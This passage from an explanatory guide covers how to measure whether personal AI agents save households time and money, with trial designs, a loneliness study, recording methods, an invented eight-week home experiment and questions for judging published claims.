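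Researchers also have to compare speed at the same quality. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), IT administrators worked on four tasks, and a random half could use an agent's suggestions. People without the agent might have given up early on a hard task, which would make them look fast. For two of the tasks, the researchers therefore estimated how much longer the group without the agent would have needed to match the other group's accuracy. Similarly, someone at home can book a hotel quickly by taking the first one on the list, so a fair test would measure how long they'd need to find one as good as the agent's.

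To learn how an agent affects households in general, researchers can offer it to a random group, as in the thermostat trials. In those trials, 73 percent of the households offered a thermostat had it installed, 19 percent declined and 8 percent had technical problems. Since people who install the device may differ from those who don't, Brandon and colleagues used the random offer as an instrumental variable. For example, if homes with the offer use 1 percent less gas on average and 73 percent of them have the device, the saving per installation is about 1.4 percent.

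Such trials have to be large. Suppose an agent saves 20 minutes a week, and weekly errand time has a standard deviation of two hours across households. Researchers would need about 560 households in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the saving, or about 1,060 if only 73 percent of those offered the agent use it. A trial that large could also put a limit on the rate of serious losses, which a single household could not do. If the roughly 770 households using the agent each gave it 20 tasks a month, it would complete almost 31,000 in two months. If none ended in a serious loss, researchers could use the rule of three to estimate that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000.

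Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of a personal agent in daily life by December 2026, although companies may have run unpublished ones. The closest is a chatbot trial by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using a browser extension that blocked 36 AI websites. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, not for company.

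The people who went two weeks without AI became slightly less lonely than the others, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial. Some said they had asked friends, family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. This suggests that the net-gain formula leaves out a loss of social contact, since someone who gets a recipe from AI has one less reason to call their sister.

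The groups reported no significant difference in working time. ChatGPT may still have saved time, because people may have got less done in the same hours without it. The loneliness result also needs some caution, because everyone knew how long they had gone without AI, and 86 percent of the two-week group completed the final survey compared with 74 percent of the one-day group. The trial accepted only people willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a week, which excluded those who valued it most.

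Taking an agent away can also reveal lost skill, but only after months of use and with a comparison group that never had the agent. Researchers could give the agent to a random half of households for six months, then take it away and have every household prepare a budget by hand. Any extra time the former users needed would be due to lost practice. Repeating the exercise a month later would show whether the skill comes back.

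### What to write down

Whichever design researchers use, the result depends on what they record:

| Outcome | How to record it | What a test without it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| All time spent | Time instructing, approving, checking and repairing, for everyone in the household | A partner who now answers the agent's questions |
| Money | Subscription, purchases, fees and refunds | Bargains that nobody needed |
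| Errors found later | A check of every result a few weeks afterwards | Failures that looked like success |
| Stress | A rating from 0 to 10 each evening | Relief from a hated chore, or constant interruptions |
| Use of the freed time | A short note each evening | Time that went into more errands |
| Payment to give up the agent | A real offer for a month without it | Benefits that people can't itemise |

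The later check should also cover the tasks people did by hand, because people forget deadlines too. Ideally, the person checking doesn't know which results came from the agent.

Payment is the hardest of these to measure accurately, since people can name any sum when nothing depends on it. Researchers can solve this by asking for the lowest sum a person would accept to give up the agent for a month, then drawing an offer at random. If the offer is at least that high, the person gets the offered amount and loses the agent for the month. Someone who exaggerates may miss an offer they would have liked to take, so it is best to tell the truth. The answer will usually be higher than what the same person would pay for a new agent. It also can't reflect mistakes the person hasn't discovered, so it doesn't replace the later check.

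### An eight-week test at home

A household can't recruit 2,000 others, but it can randomise its own errands. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A couple with a school-age child goes through two months of emails, card statements and calendar entries and lists the errands an agent could do. They leave out medication and investments, where a mistake could be serious, and flights, which they book too rarely to learn anything from an eight-week test. For each of the five remaining tasks, they write down what counts as finished and guess how much time the agent will save, to compare with the result. They also spend an hour explaining the recurring tasks to the agent.

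They expect eight grocery orders, so they write "agent" on four slips of paper and "by hand" on four, and draw one each week. They do the same for the other tasks. A phone timer runs whenever either of them works on an errand, including when they approve a request or correct a mistake. After eight weeks, the averages in minutes per task are:

| Task | Number of times | By hand | Instructing the agent | Checking and repairs |
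|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery order | 8 | 25 | 3 | 7 |
| Return | 6 | 30 | 4 | 11 |
| Batch of school dates | 8 | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| A day's email sorting | 40 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Appointment | 6 | 20 | 5 | 18 |

Two weeks later, when the card statement has arrived, the couple check all the results. One of the agent's four grocery orders included an unwanted 2-dollar item, which averages 50 cents per order. The agent and the parents had each entered one school date wrong, but neither mistake caused any harm. On one of the 20 days it sorted the email, the agent archived an invoice, and the couple paid a 45-dollar late fee, which averages 2.25 dollars per day of sorting.

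The couple's time is worth 20 dollars an hour, and the agent costs 40 dollars for the two months. The table gives the gain per task in dollars, before subtracting the subscription. The bottom row gives what the couple would gain over eight weeks, after paying for the subscription, if the agent did all five tasks every time.

| Task | Counting only instructions | With checking and repairs | With errors found later | Decision |
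|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery order | +7.33 | +5.00 | +4.50 | Keep |
| Return | +8.67 | +5.00 | +5.00 | Keep, but look for the refund |
| School dates | +4.33 | +2.67 | +2.67 | Keep |
| Email sorting | +3.67 | +1.67 | −0.58 | Drop in its present form |
| Appointment | +5.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | Drop |
| **All tasks, eight weeks** | **+282** | **+112** | **+18** | |

If the couple had counted only the time spent giving instructions, they would have kept using the agent for every task and believed they were 282 dollars better off. Counting supervision time lowers that figure by 170 dollars and turns appointments into a loss, because the agent kept asking about times. The late fee turns email sorting into a loss too, though it had looked like the most valuable task because it comes up every weekday. By keeping only groceries, returns and school dates, they gain about 47 dollars in eight weeks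 instead of 18, before a one-time deduction of 20 dollars for the hour spent explaining.

Some of these decisions rest on stronger evidence than others. Suppose all four of the agent's grocery orders took less time than all four orders by hand. If the agent made no difference, the random draw would produce that result only once in 70 times. With three appointments on each side, even a perfect split would happen by chance once in 20 times, so a difference of three minutes is very weak evidence. Dropping appointments is still reasonable, because the couple has no evidence that the agent helps. But if one of them dreads phone calls and would pay 5 dollars to avoid one, handing over each appointment becomes a gain of 4 dollars.

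The email result depends on a single invoice. If such a fee really comes up half as often, they gain 54 cents a day from sorting. They could have the agent label messages without archiving any and test that for another eight weeks.

All three returns went well, but an agent that lost one refund in ten without anyone noticing would still get three in a row right 73 percent of the time. At 60 dollars a refund, those losses would average 6 dollars per return, more than the 5 dollars they gain. Spending two minutes checking for each refund costs 67 cents, so they should keep doing it. They also can't learn much about serious losses from this test. The agent completed 34 tasks without one, but the true rate could plausibly still be almost 9 percent, so they still need a separate card and limited access to their accounts.

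### Questions for a published claim

The same problems come up in claims by companies, consultants and researchers, and a reader can look for them without redoing the study:

- What would people have done without the agent, and would they have done the task at all?
- Did anyone measure the time, or does the figure come from memory or a forecast?
- Does the time include instructing, checking and repairs by everyone in the household?
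- Did someone look for errors weeks later, including in the work people did by hand?
- Does the result include people who declined the agent or stopped using it?
- Which fees, purchases and rare losses does the calculation subtract?
- How many of the users in the total exist today?
- What is an hour worth in the calculation, and does rest count?
- Who paid for the study, and would they have published a disappointing result?
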